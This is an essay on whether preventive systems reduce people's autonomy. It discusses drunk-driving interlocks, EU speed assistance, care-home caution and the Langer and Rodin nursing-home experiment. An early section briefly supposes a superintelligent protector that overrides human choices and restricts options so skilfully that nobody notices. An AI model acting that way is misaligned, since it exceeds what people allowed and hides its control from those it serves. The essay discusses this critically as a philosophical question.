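# Whether people keep meaningful choices when powerful systems prevent harm

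## The argument and the four things people might lose

Preventive governance stops harmful acts before they happen instead of punishing them afterwards. Governments have long practised it on a small scale. For example, the law professor Michael Rich notes in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) that West Germany made steering-column locks compulsory on all new vehicles to stop car theft. Sensors and computers now make much wider prevention feasible. Writers on ethics and law have considered cases ranging from cars that will not start for a drunk driver to a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual task.

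Much of the worry about such systems concerns error and abuse, such as a faulty sensor or a corrupt official. Some philosophers object even to a system without these faults. They think a protector strong enough to prevent nearly all serious harm would deprive people of their autonomy, which means directing one's own life through choices that are one's own and take effect.

### The loss-of-autonomy argument

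The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Reliable prevention of serious harm requires the power to foresee what people are about to do and to override their choices.
2. Living under that power removes something that autonomy needs.
3. Autonomy is a large part of a good life.
4. So a society under such protection is worse in an important respect, and the safety it gains may not make up for the loss.

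None of these steps depends on the system having bad aims. Suppose it aims at exactly what the population values (the assumption of shared values). People who value peace still lose their tempers, so the system still needs the power to foresee and override what they do, and people still live under that power. Defenders of the argument therefore expect it to hold even when values are shared.

In *Living with AI*, Huw Price and Karina Vold (2018) call this worry the "destination" problem. It remains after people have solved the "getting started" problem of how to tell powerful machines what to aim for. Machines that act more morally than humans do might restrict human options so skilfully that nobody notices the limits. The philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further and thinks that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

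Shared values weaken the argument in one way, because a system that agrees with the population will seldom need to overrule anyone. Whatever people lose must then be something that a power can take from them even when it is rarely used, or something they can lack even when they get what they want. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall describes a case of the second kind, adapting a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A person has almost no options but by luck leads the life she would have chosen anyway. Wall concludes that she lacks control over her life, even though it largely fits her values.

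The premise that autonomy is a large part of a good life needs more support than it usually gets. Wall treats autonomy as one ingredient of well-being, along with others such as knowledge and achievement, but this leaves open how much it matters. If it matters little, gains in safety easily outweigh its loss. Wall also mentions, but sets aside, the view that a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even if the treatment would be best for her. Someone who holds that view will not simply weigh extra safety against lost autonomy. The argument is therefore stronger for people who think autonomy demands respect than for people who count it as a benefit.

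### Deterrence and prevention

Criminal law works mainly by deterrence, which discourages an act by threatening a penalty but leaves the person able to do it. Rich contrasts telling people that they "shouldn't" do something with prevention, which means arranging matters so that they "can't". A traffic camera that identifies every driver who runs a red light is still a deterrent, however well it works. A device that senses the red light and applies the brakes is prevention, because it bypasses the driver's decision.

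Thomas Hobbes thought that threats remove no freedom, since fear is not a physical obstacle. Most modern philosophers in his tradition disagree, and Michael Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, explains their reasoning with a mugger who demands a wallet at knifepoint. The victim can still keep his wallet, or avoid being stabbed by handing it over. The threat removes only the combination of keeping the wallet and not being stabbed.

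The same analysis applies to laws. Under perfect deterrence, people can still break the law, but they can't escape the penalty. Prevention removes the option of breaking it at all. The difference matters most to someone with an unusually good reason to break the law, such as a driver who speeds to a hospital and accepts the fine. Rich lists the loss of beneficial lawbreaking among the drawbacks of making crimes impossible.

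But prevention is not worse than coercion in every respect. Garnett argues that freedom from coercion and freedom from physical prevention are distinct goods, and that people have reason to care about both. A driver who obeys the speed limit out of fear still acts, but under pressure. If the car cannot exceed the limit, the driver faces no threat and drives freely within it.

The premise that prevention needs foresight is weak for simple rules. A speed governor needs only data on the car's speed and the road's limit. But most crimes, as Rich points out, depend on a person's state of mind or on circumstances that no instrument measures perfectly, so a preventive device will block some innocent acts, miss some guilty ones, or both. To do better, it would have to detect intentions. In a newspaper article that Elon University summarised, Rich accepted perfect prevention for strict-liability offences,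 which need no guilty intention, but rejected it for most others because it threatens freedom of thought. The God Machine, a thought experiment about a machine that stops people from deciding to commit grave crimes, goes well beyond what he accepted. The foresight premise is therefore strongest for deliberate killing and similar harms, which people most want a protector to stop.

### Harm to others and a person's own good

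Many people's first reply to the argument is that nobody has a right to hurt others, so a system that stops them takes nothing they were entitled to. The classic statement behind this reply is the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), under which society may exercise power over a member against his will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not enough to justify it.

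The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism gives three conditions for it: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare. By this definition, forbidding a man to climb a dangerous mountain alone, purely to save his life, is paternalism, but taking a drunk man's keys to protect pedestrians is not. A system that prevents nearly all serious harm would interfere in both ways, because people seriously harm themselves as well as each other, and part of what it does would violate Mill's principle.

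How much conduct a protector may interfere with depends on how one reads Mill. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings. On the harm-causation reading, society may interfere only with conduct that is itself harmful. On the general-prevention reading, it may also interfere with harmless conduct whenever this prevents harm, for example by compelling people to assist others. The choice hardly matters for a law against assault, but it matters a great deal for a very capable protector, because a system that can trace distant consequences will find some connection to harm in a vast number of ordinary acts. The general-prevention reading would expose all of them to interference.

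Mill's principle also differs from the loss-of-autonomy argument because it concerns when society may use its power, not what people lose when it does. People can lose something even when that use is justified. Rich and Wall both separate these questions. Rich treats a ban on crime as a restriction of autonomy that is usually well justified. Wall distinguishes an interest in having an option from a claim to it, which is an interest weighty enough to impose duties on others. A criminal may have an interest in an option but no claim to it.

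### What autonomy requires

Most later writers on autonomy start from the account that the philosopher Joseph Raz gave in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his account, an autonomous person must have the mental abilities to form aims and plan how to reach them, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

Raz's best-known example concerns the range of options. A man falls into a pit and cannot get out. He has food and water and can decide when to eat or sleep, but nothing he decides matters much. As Wall points out, nobody has to have pushed or tricked him into the pit, so bad luck alone can destroy autonomy. Independence is a separate condition because a skilled manipulator may control how even a person with excellent judgement uses it.

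People could lose four things to a strong protector. It could interfere with any of Raz's three conditions, and also with the effect of people's choices on the world, which Raz does not list separately.

- Fewer options: the range of options is the set of significantly different things a person is able to do. A village loses its only bus, and a teenager who cannot drive has nowhere to go in the evening.
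- Subjection to another's power, or domination: another party has an uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not it uses that power. A tenant's landlord could evict her on a whim, and although he never has, she is careful to laugh at his jokes.
- Outcomes that no longer depend on choice: an outcome has counterfactual dependence on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. A small boy turns a toy steering wheel in the back seat, and the car goes where his mother drives it.
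- A weakened capacity to choose: this capacity consists of the skills, confidence and independent judgement that choosing requires. A man who has followed satellite navigation for ten years gets lost in his own city when his phone dies.

Each loss can happen without the others. The tenant has as many options as her neighbours and her decisions take effect, but she lives at someone else's discretion. The philosopher Philip Pettit bases his theory of freedom on cases like hers. The boy has nothing to fear from his mother and can turn his wheel whichever way he likes, but his choices have no effect.

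Philosophers disagree about how much domination adds to the badness of losing options. Wall thinks wrongful interference is worse than an equal natural obstacle because it spoils the relationship in which it occurs. He therefore thinks the extra badness is large when a spouse or an employer interferes, but "vanishingly small" when a large, impersonal government does. If he is right, a distant protector that rarely stepped in would take little from people beyond the acts it blocked. But a system able to foresee what each person is about to do would have to follow each person closely, so its interference might be more like an employer's than an impersonal government's.

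Weakened capacity is the hardest of the four to detect, because it builds up slowly and the person losing it may not notice. Rich describes two ways prevention could change people's character. They may come to regard an impossible act as simply "not done", which strengthens good norms and makes the device less necessary. They may also come to follow unimportant rules without thinking. Rich later wrote a newspaper column titled *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*. Neither effect follows from the definition of prevention, and showing which is larger would require evidence about actual people.

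### What counts as a meaningful choice

As a reasonable first test, a choice is meaningful if a person uses their own judgement to select between significantly different options that they could value, and if their selection affects what happens. This test gives different results for the four losses.

In judging the range of people's options, importance matters more than number. Wall contrasts different dishes on a menu with the basic issues of a life, such as occupation, intimate relationships and political activity. A system that blocked violence and left all of these alone would remove very few options that most people ever try to take. But Wall adds that a general list of basic freedoms will miss options that have become vital to a particular person because he has built his life around them, as a family farmer has with his farm.

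Raz wrote that "the ideal of autonomy requires only the availability of morally acceptable options." On his view, losing the option to murder takes nothing of value from a person's autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* judges this too strong. Wall agrees, using the philosopher Bernard Williams's portrait of Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks Gauguin has a real interest in being able to go, even though he wrongs his family by going. The example is persuasive for ordinary wrongs that are part of worthwhile projects, but much less so for murder. Someone who objects to a protector that stops only murder would need to point to some other loss.

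Counterfactual dependence sets a stricter standard. Wall imagines someone who deliberates carefully over several options and picks one, then learns that it was the only one open to her. She did what she would have done anyway, but she may still judge that her choice lacked something. A parent who decides to keep a child safe in a world where no child can come to harm is in a similar position. Under domination, a choice can pass the whole test and still be one that someone else permitted. A person's capacity to choose can also wear away over years, even when a single decision is entirely her own.

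### Whether safety protects autonomy

The opposing position starts from the same concern for autonomy. Violence and early death destroy choices more completely than any preventive system would. A woman who dies at twenty loses every later decision, and a man who fears his neighbours stays indoors. If a protector prevents these harms, people might gain far more autonomy than they give up.

Raz's pit supports this position because it shows that people can lose options without anyone interfering. Wall makes the same point with travel plans, which either a pandemic or a government can cancel. If both count as losses of autonomy, then protection against disease, accident and assault counts as a gain in autonomy. Would-be offenders gain too. Rich observes that when a device stops people from committing a crime, they don't go to prison, their families stay together, and the police have less reason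 to stop innocent people.

Whether the gains exceed the costs depends partly on how dangerous life was before. A protector could add years of choosing to many lives where killings are common, but where they are rare, only a few people gain while everyone comes under the new power. Protection also helps some of the four things more than others. It clearly widens the range of options. It may also reduce domination by freeing people from violent husbands and local gangs, though it places them all under one much stronger party. It does less for counterfactual dependence and the capacity to choose, because extra years of life contain few real choices if the protector settles how things turn out.

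Although Price and Vold worry about where powerful systems could lead, they accept that losing some freedoms is progress. Their first example is the freedom to keep slaves. Abolition took one option from slaveholders and gave enslaved people most of theirs, so it may be the best case for closing off a terrible option for the sake of autonomy. But legislators abolished slavery through ordinary laws, which people could still disobey and later legislators could still amend. The example therefore gives weaker support for a protector that nobody can disobey or overrule.

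## Cars that refuse to start for drunk drivers or resist speeding

Drunk driving is a serious crime that governments already try to block as well as punish. In the United States, 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, according to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets safety standards for cars. The Star-Telegram reported the agency's 2024 figure as 11,904.

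Courts order many convicted drunk drivers to install an alcohol interlock, which stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. European law requires a milder device in every new car to discourage speeding. The US Congress has ordered technology that would keep any drunk driver from operating a new car, but no rule requiring it is in force yet.

### How an ignition interlock works

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester wired into a car's starting circuit. The driver blows into a tube, and any alcohol in the breath reacts in a sensor to produce a small electric current, which the device uses to estimate the driver's blood alcohol. If the estimate is above a set limit, the car won't start. Most interlocks also require further samples during the journey, because a sober friend could otherwise start the car for a drunk driver. If the driver fails one of these later tests,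 the device logs the failure and may set off an alarm, but it doesn't cut the engine, because stopping suddenly in traffic would be dangerous.

Rich treats a court-ordered interlock as a traditional crime-control measure, much like a restraining order. A court's finding that the person drove drunk justifies the restriction. A rule that put an interlock in every new car would need some other justification. He calls such a rule an "impossibility structure", a government measure that makes a crime practically impossible for everyone, whether or not they have ever offended.

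Having to blow into a breath tube is itself a burden. Rich thinks forcing people to act usually intrudes on their autonomy more than stopping them from acting, so he considers a sensor that needs no help from the driver less intrusive than a tube. In the 1970s NHTSA briefly required new cars to have an interlock that kept them from running unless the driver wore a seat belt. Congress banned the requirement after the public complained of "Big Brotherism". But a seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, so that interlock was paternalistic in a way that a device against drunk driving is not.

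### What happens when the interlock comes off

*In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026) reports that interlocks have blocked more than 5.7 million starts since 2006, including more than 336,000 in 2025. The count comes from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group that wants these devices in more cars. It doesn't measure how many crashes the interlocks prevented. A blocked driver may have tried again an hour later, borrowed another car or called a taxi, and most drunk journeys end without a collision.

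A better test compares rearrests for drunk driving among convicted drivers who have an interlock and similar drivers who don't. NHTSA calls interlocks "proven effective" for people with a previous conviction, and Rich also says they reduce reoffending. Repeat offences generally fall while drivers have an interlock, then climb back to about the usual rate after it is removed. Drivers who accept an interlock may be more careful than those who drive without a licence, which would bias the comparison, but that difference can't easily explain why the same drivers reoffend more once the device is gone.

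This pattern suggests that interlocks stop people from driving drunk while the devices are installed but do little to change their behavior afterward. If months of sober starts had built a lasting habit, it should have persisted once the interlock was removed. The pattern also doesn't support the fear that prevention weakens self-control, since drivers who had relied on an interlock seem about as likely to drive drunk afterward as they would have been without one.

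Statewide death counts are harder to interpret. Some states require interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving, and others only for repeat offenders or those with very high alcohol readings. Alcohol-related deaths have tended to be lower in states with the wider requirement, after allowing for other differences between states. But a state that toughens its interlock law may also increase policing, and the two effects are difficult to separate. The national total is even less informative, because only a small share of American cars have an interlock. Walford notes that drunk-driving deaths have risen by 17 per cent since 2019, but this is weak evidence about whether the devices work.

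Evidence from convicted drivers also can't show how a universal device would affect people who grew up with it. Rich argues that punishment teaches offenders and the public that an act is wrong, and that a device that prevents the act also removes the chance to teach this. Convicted drivers have already had that lesson, but someone who has only ever owned cars that won't start for drunk drivers might never have needed to think about drunk driving, and might do it in a borrowed older car. Rich expects this loss to be small for drunk driving, because courts would still punish people who evaded the device or drove recklessly in other ways.

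### Speed assistance that drivers can override

By 2026, EU Regulation 2019/2144 requires intelligent speed assistance in every new car sold in the EU. The system works out the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. When the car goes over the limit, the system warns the driver, pushes back through the accelerator pedal, or reduces power. The driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder, because the regulation requires that drivers still be able to exceed the limit. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

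European drivers can therefore still speed with a little more effort, though anyone who wants to speed every day has to switch the system off every day. This leaves drivers' options almost intact, but the safety gain depends on how many of them override the system.

Edward Cheng, a law professor, has a theory of why a mild device like this might achieve more than a heavy fine. *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (Cheng, 2006) contrasts "fiat", a legal command backed by punishment, with "structure", which changes the surroundings so that the unwanted act becomes harder or less rewarding. Cheng imagines a country where people post their letters in open wicker baskets. Nosy neighbours read the letters, and the police can't watch every basket. Steel boxes with hinged openings solve the problem with hardly any policing.

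Cheng uses speeding as an example of a missed opportunity for structure. Police catch only a small fraction of speeding drivers, so the threat of punishment deters few people. Cheng cites research in which a 50 per cent chance of punishment had some deterrent effect, while a 10 per cent chance had almost none. Heavier penalties don't make up for the low chance of being caught. When nearly everyone breaks a law, police officers can pick whom to stop, and drivers come to feel entitled to a "sporting chance" of getting away with it. A device in the car that resists speeding treats all drivers alike, and the government has to supervise only a few manufacturers instead of millions of motorists.

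Cheng counts both surveillance cameras and physical obstacles, like the steel mailbox, as structure. Interlocks and speed assistance are both obstacles, although speed assistance is much easier to defeat. Cheng doesn't expect any structure to stop everyone. A thief with a welding torch can still open a steel mailbox, but the police can concentrate on the few people who go to that trouble.

Rich is less confident about those few. He warns that police may lose interest in a crime once it becomes rare, which would leave the most determined offenders with little to fear. Some would-be drunk drivers might also switch to drugs the sensor can't detect.

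Like Rich, Cheng thinks prevention can strengthen good norms, though he admits this is an open empirical question. Controls on some roads might even make drivers speed more on other roads, because people who are used to a device may stop policing themselves. Drivers' behavior after interlocks are removed gives little support to the idea that prevention strengthens norms, at least for people who have already been convicted.

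### The American mandate

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, would extend prevention from convicted drivers to everyone who buys a new car. It requires NHTSA to write a safety standard under which new passenger vehicles must detect an impaired driver "passively", meaning without any action by the people inside, and then "prevent or limit" their own operation. A manufacturer could meet the standard with a sensor that detects whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, a system that monitors the driver's performance and identifies whether the driver "may be impaired", or both.

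A blood-alcohol sensor enforces a numerical limit already set by law, while a system that tracks eye movements and steering applies a much vaguer standard and could stop someone who has broken no law. Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the mandate, lists tiredness, prescription medicines and diabetes among the things that might trigger such a system.

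NHTSA had three years to issue the standard and missed the November 2024 deadline. The law allows an extension of up to three more years, with annual reports to Congress. In its February 2026 report, the agency wrote that it was committed to a rule but knew of no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Touch and breath sensors are still in development, and most of the cameras already in cars monitor drivers for drowsiness or inattention.

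Opponents in Congress have tried to end the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to defund it. Fifty-seven Republicans voted with the majority, according to Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026). In April, Roy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) proposed repealing section 24220. Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) reported in late October that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule. Carmakers don't have to install anything until the agency issues a final rule.

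Many critics call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that officials could use it to turn off people's cars. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, rejects the claim that the government will soon do this remotely, and even Blaze Media's October article accepts that the law does not create a remote shutoff. Instead, regulators and manufacturers would decide in advance what counts as impairment, and the car would apply their decision with nobody present for the driver to argue with. Rich adds that once a car contains this equipment, insurers, advertisers and police will press for access to its data or for extra functions such as location tracking.

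### Emergencies

Sometimes breaking the rule is the right thing to do. Rich imagines a husband who has drunk more than the legal limit when his pregnant wife goes into labour, and nobody else can drive her to hospital. A police officer or a court could excuse him afterwards, but an interlock would stop him as it would any other drunk driver.

Rich thinks an override button that lets the car start and alerts the police would work badly. Drunk people are poor judges of what counts as an emergency, so many would press the button without good reason. The police would have to follow up every alert, which would use up much of the effort the device was meant to save. A sober driver whose sensor had failed might face a roadside interview more unpleasant than being unable to start the car. Rich also sees an advantage in having no exceptions, since an expectant father who knew his car would never start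 after he'd had a few drinks might stay sober near the due date.

His objections are strong against letting drivers freely override an alcohol interlock, but they don't apply to speeding. A driver who overrides European speed assistance on the way to hospital is usually sober and can judge the risk. A driver deciding whether to override an interlock may be too drunk to do so.

There are also options between a car that won't start and an unrestricted override. The phrase "prevent or limit" in section 24220 seems to allow a car that moves only at low speed once it detects alcohol. Or a car could permit one journey, record it, and leave the driver to justify it in court. That would replace prevention with deterrence for the rare driver with a good excuse, but it would also let some dishonest drivers through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often real emergencies arise. Rich is probably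 right that they are very rare where ambulances and taxis are available, though they are likely to be more common in remote areas.

### False positives

Any detector will sometimes stop a sober driver, and this is a serious problem because sober trips far outnumber drunk ones. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and about 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020.

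A detector that was 99.9 per cent accurate for both drunk and sober drivers would misjudge one trip in a thousand. It would catch nearly all of the 127 million drunk trips, but it would also block about 227 million sober ones, so almost two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA estimates that this level of accuracy would produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, but simple multiplication gives a larger number. The agency knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9 per cent accuracy.

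Manufacturers have made a similar point. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that their trade association told regulators an error on even one trip in 10,000 could leave thousands of sober drivers a day with cars that won't run. By NHTSA's count of trips, that error rate would mean about 62,000 such cases a day.

In practice, a good alcohol sensor would mostly misjudge drivers close to the legal limit. Rich has less sympathy for them, because even a legal amount of alcohol makes driving more dangerous. He suggests setting the cut-off slightly below the limit, so that the device stops more drunk drivers but also stops some who are just under the limit. He admits that this reverses the legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to convict one innocent person. But a driver who can't start her car isn't sent to prison and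 doesn't get a criminal record.

This defence doesn't help a driver who has drunk nothing but whose sensor breaks. Rich thinks this driver has the strongest complaint, since she may miss work or a medical appointment. A system that infers impairment from driving could be wrong about anyone. Thomas Massie, the Republican congressman who proposed removing the mandate's funding, describes a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet and whose car then classifies her as impaired. NHTSA is also worried about what a car should do if it detects impairment while moving, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent.

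Better sensors and regular inspections would reduce errors, and appeals could correct some of the rest. In American law a driver's licence is a form of property that the state can't take away without a fair procedure. A hearing before each blocked start would make the device useless, but the Supreme Court has allowed states to suspend licences first and hold a hearing later. Rich recommends the same approach for blocked starts, with the device's record as evidence. In its January article, Blaze Media complains that federal law guarantees no appeal, no time limit on a lockout and no human review.

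An appeal can't undo a missed journey, but it can get a faulty device fixed and its owner compensated. It also reduces domination, because drivers who can challenge a decision are no longer wholly subject to the power of whoever made it. But appeals require giving up some privacy. Robert Strassburger, whose industry group is developing the sensors with the government, has promised that the data would "never leave the vehicle", but a driver who wants to prove that the sensor was wrong will need the car to have kept a record, which other people could obtain.

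### Disobedience as a test of law

People sometimes find out that a law is unjust because someone breaks it. Rich gives several American examples. Mildred and Richard Loving broke Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and their challenge to their convictions led the Supreme Court to strike it down. John Lawrence and Tyrone Garner broke Texas's law against gay sex, and the Court struck that down after they challenged their convictions. Civil rights protesters sat where they were legally trespassing, and their willingness to face arrest was part of their message. If a device had made these acts impossible, there would have been no convictions to appeal and no arrests for the public to see.

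Rich thinks prevention can also hide a law. A trial gives people a chance to ask whether the law is fair, but a device removes an option. Someone who never had the option may not notice its absence, or may not realise that the government is responsible. The law could then stay the same long after most people stopped believing in it.

This objection is weak for drunk driving, as Rich himself says. Few people think that laws against drunk driving are fundamentally unjust, and those who do can argue against them without driving drunk. The mandate has also drawn public attention. NHTSA received more than 3,000 distinct comments when it asked the public for information, and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to stop it. Americans also got rid of the seat-belt interlock through ordinary politics. A device that annoys nearly every driver may attract more opposition than a law that police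 rarely enforce.

But this reply works only if the device bothers a lot of people. Most Virginians had no wish to marry someone of another race, so a system that quietly refused marriage licences to mixed couples would have inconvenienced few voters. The couples would have had no conviction to appeal. Politics is a reasonable substitute for disobedience when a rule burdens the majority, but a poor one when it burdens only an unpopular minority. People burdened by such a rule would need another way to challenge it, such as a right to sue over the device itself.

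### How much a driver loses

A reliable alcohol sensor stops a driver from using a particular car while she is over the legal limit. She can still drink and get home by taxi, by bus or with a sober friend. The journey may matter to her, but driving it drunk rarely does. On Wall's view that the importance of options counts for more than their number, the sensor barely reduces her range of options. The loss is larger for someone who lives twenty miles from the nearest bus stop, because the device may also remove the only way home.

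A driver whose car has an alcohol sensor can still affect what happens, but she has to make her choices earlier. Whether she drives home depends on whether she ordered a third drink at ten, knowing about the sensor, rather than on what she decides in the car park at midnight. Because the rule is simple and predictable, people can plan their evening around the device much as they plan around the time of the last train.

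An unreliable sensor is worse, because it can stop anyone from driving without warning, including people who never drink. A driver who loses little to one device could also lose much more to a hundred. Rich fears that people who get used to a well-designed device against drunk driving will look less carefully at the next proposal, which might cover conduct that is less dangerous or harder to define.

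## Care homes, where protection and choice already compete

The people who run care homes mostly mean well and have far more power than the residents they protect. Staff decide when the front door opens, when lunch is served and who keeps the pills. A resident who dislikes these arrangements can seldom leave without help, and she may need the same staff to get her out of bed. A care home can regulate nearly everything she does, whereas an alcohol sensor in a car prevents only one act. Because the home acts mainly for her own good, overriding her wishes is often paternalism.

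Staff have good reasons to be cautious. A broken hip can kill an eighty-five-year-old, and someone with dementia who walks out on a January night may freeze. Staff also have a duty of care, a legal and professional obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The duty doesn't require them to remove every risk, but it makes managers favour safety, because families sue over falls and hardly ever over prolonged boredom.

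### The dignity of risk

The best-known objection to this caution came from work with younger people. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the term of the time), Perske (1972) argued that people with intellectual disabilities should have a "fair and prudent share" of life's ordinary risks. He ran an association for them in Omaha, Nebraska, and had toured services in Sweden and Denmark. Other reformers already wanted to integrate disabled people into ordinary housing and jobs, but according to the University of Oregon's page on the article, Perske went further than many of them by extending the same reasoning to risk.

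Some of what he saw would have alarmed an American manager. One Stockholm youth club gave full membership only to people who had learned to travel alone to its room in the city centre. Leaders took members to unfamiliar districts and expected them to find their own way home by asking strangers and picking the right bus. In Örebro, a nineteen-year-old with Down's syndrome worked a punch press that could have crushed his hand. A foreman there taught deaf men to watch their lathes closely, because they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break.

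Perske also tells of Billy, a severely disabled ten-year-old who wandered away from an institution into freezing woods. Two disabled teenagers, Ray and Elmer, asked to join the search. Their request went "through channels" for some time before they got permission, and then they found him. Another 75 teenagers with similar disabilities lived at the institution, and Perske thinks they might have searched faster than the staff if anyone had let them get used to taking risks.

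Perske believed that overprotection stunts people's development, because they learn to handle danger by meeting some of it. This claim concerns people's capacity to choose, and he offers little evidence for it. He watched people at work, but he didn't count injuries or compare these workers with others in more sheltered places. He also believed that too much protection insults people, and that there can be a "dehumanizing indignity in safety". Injury counts wouldn't refute this second belief, but anyone who holds it still has to weigh the insult against serious injuries, such as a crushed hand.

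Not every safety measure is an insult. Perske complains that local governments demanded an outside fire escape and expensive detection systems before a few disabled people could share a two-storey house, though a staff member's family could move in without them. A fire escape doesn't limit the choices of the people inside, and it may save someone who is slow on the stairs. The drawback is that fewer ordinary houses become available to rent. A rule that keeps men and women in separate dormitories, sometimes for life, does much more harm. At one Swedish workshop, Perske met Bö and Marie, who both had spastic paralysis and were planning, with professional help, to live together one day.

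Perske wanted people to take risks that suited their abilities, not unlimited risks, which left professionals to decide what was suitable. Some of the Swedish exercises were also staged. Leaders of a day's outing might be "called away" so that the members had to manage alone, as part of what the organiser called "hidden social training". The members gained options and skills. But the dignity of risk, as Perske described it, does little to reduce domination, because other people still decided how much danger the members would meet and didn't always tell them.

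The risks in his examples also fall mainly on the people who take them. If someone gets lost in Stockholm, nobody else suffers much. So his argument counts against a society-wide protector only where the protector would stop people from endangering themselves, not others.

The idea spread well beyond Scandinavia. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* describes this early work as the foundation of person-centred planning, which builds support around the life a person wants to lead. Carers for the elderly also adopted the phrase "dignity of risk". But an eighty-year-old has less time than a teenager to benefit from learning through mistakes, so the case for giving her more choice depends more on how it improves her life now.

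### Two floors of a nursing home

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested this with an experiment, reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that many residents of institutions were in poor condition partly because they lived in a "virtually decision-free environment". If so, some of the damage might be reversible. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), Langer and colleagues at Yale found in other research that elderly people's memory improved when they had more reason to remember things, such as a small gift for success.

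The experiment took place in 1973 at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. Langer and Rodin chose two floors with similar residents and decided at random which floor would get which treatment. The home's administrator then called a meeting in the lounge of each floor, stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second.

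Residents on the fourth floor also had real choices, such as where to meet their guests and which activities to take part in, and each had a houseplant to care for. On the second floor, the staff made these decisions and looked after the residents' plants.

Residents on the fourth floor did better than those on the second in alertness, active participation and general well-being. The World Database of Happiness, in its entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, gives happiness scores for 45 residents, about half of the 91 in the experiment. Between the week before the meetings and three weeks after them, the average score rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but neither change was large.

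Langer and Rodin returned eighteen months later and concluded from nurses' ratings and health records that the benefits had lasted. The experiment became famous because caring for a houseplant and making a few decisions seemed to have halved the death rate. In the group with more choice, 7 of the 47 residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group.

### The correction to the death count

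The follow-up paper reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in deaths. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a result is from the value expected if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a score above 1.96 significant. About a year later, the journal printed a correction that cut the score to 1.73. According to the correction, the result was "only marginally significant" and readers should interpret the deaths more cautiously.

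Green (2014), a psychologist, looked up the original notice and gives the new score as 1.74, which he converts to a probability of about 0.08. If the treatment had no effect on survival, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about eight times in a hundred. He doubts that the journal would have published such a result as a finding. Twenty residents died in all, so an even split would have meant about ten deaths in each group, and the celebrated result differs from that by about three deaths per group.

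Mike Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, goes too far the other way when he concludes that "there was no true effect on mortality". A statistically non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect. Green calculates from the same death counts that the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the group with less choice. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, so the figures fit a large benefit from more choice, no benefit or slight harm.

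Few readers seem to have noticed the correction. The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that the psychologist James Coyne, one of Langer's harshest critics, counted 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction. In 2010, Harvard Magazine still reported that the plants and decisions had improved residents' longevity.

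### What one floor per treatment can show

The assignment by floor is a more serious weakness than the arithmetic because it affects every result. Langer and Rodin randomised two floors rather than 91 individuals. This kept neighbours from comparing what they had been told, but, as Hall points out, one floor may have had more sunshine, fitter residents or kinder nurses. The happiness scores suggest that the floors did differ at the start. The fourth floor was 0.32 points ahead before the talks, nearly as much as it gained afterwards.

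Measuring residents before and after the treatment accounts for constant differences between the floors, but not for changes during the experiment, such as a popular nurse leaving the second floor. With only one floor per treatment, no statistical test can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the floor. Separating them would have required more floors, not just more residents on each floor.

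Even if the treatment caused the improvement, choice may not have been the reason. Residents on the fourth floor were given an encouraging talk, some real decisions to make and a plant, all at once. Coyne suspects that plants and pets help residents by changing health-related behaviour, for instance by getting them to move about more. The talk on the second floor could also have done harm, since the person who ran the home told residents that others were responsible for them. The experiment had no untreated floor to compare with either group.

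The psychologist Stuart McKelvie, who reread both papers during an email discussion with Green, reported that the raters didn't know which treatment a resident had received. That makes it less likely that they favoured the floor that was meant to improve. He found no serious errors of method in either paper, although he wanted to see the results replicated. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a little more responsibility can make residents livelier for a while, but poor evidence that choice helps them live longer.

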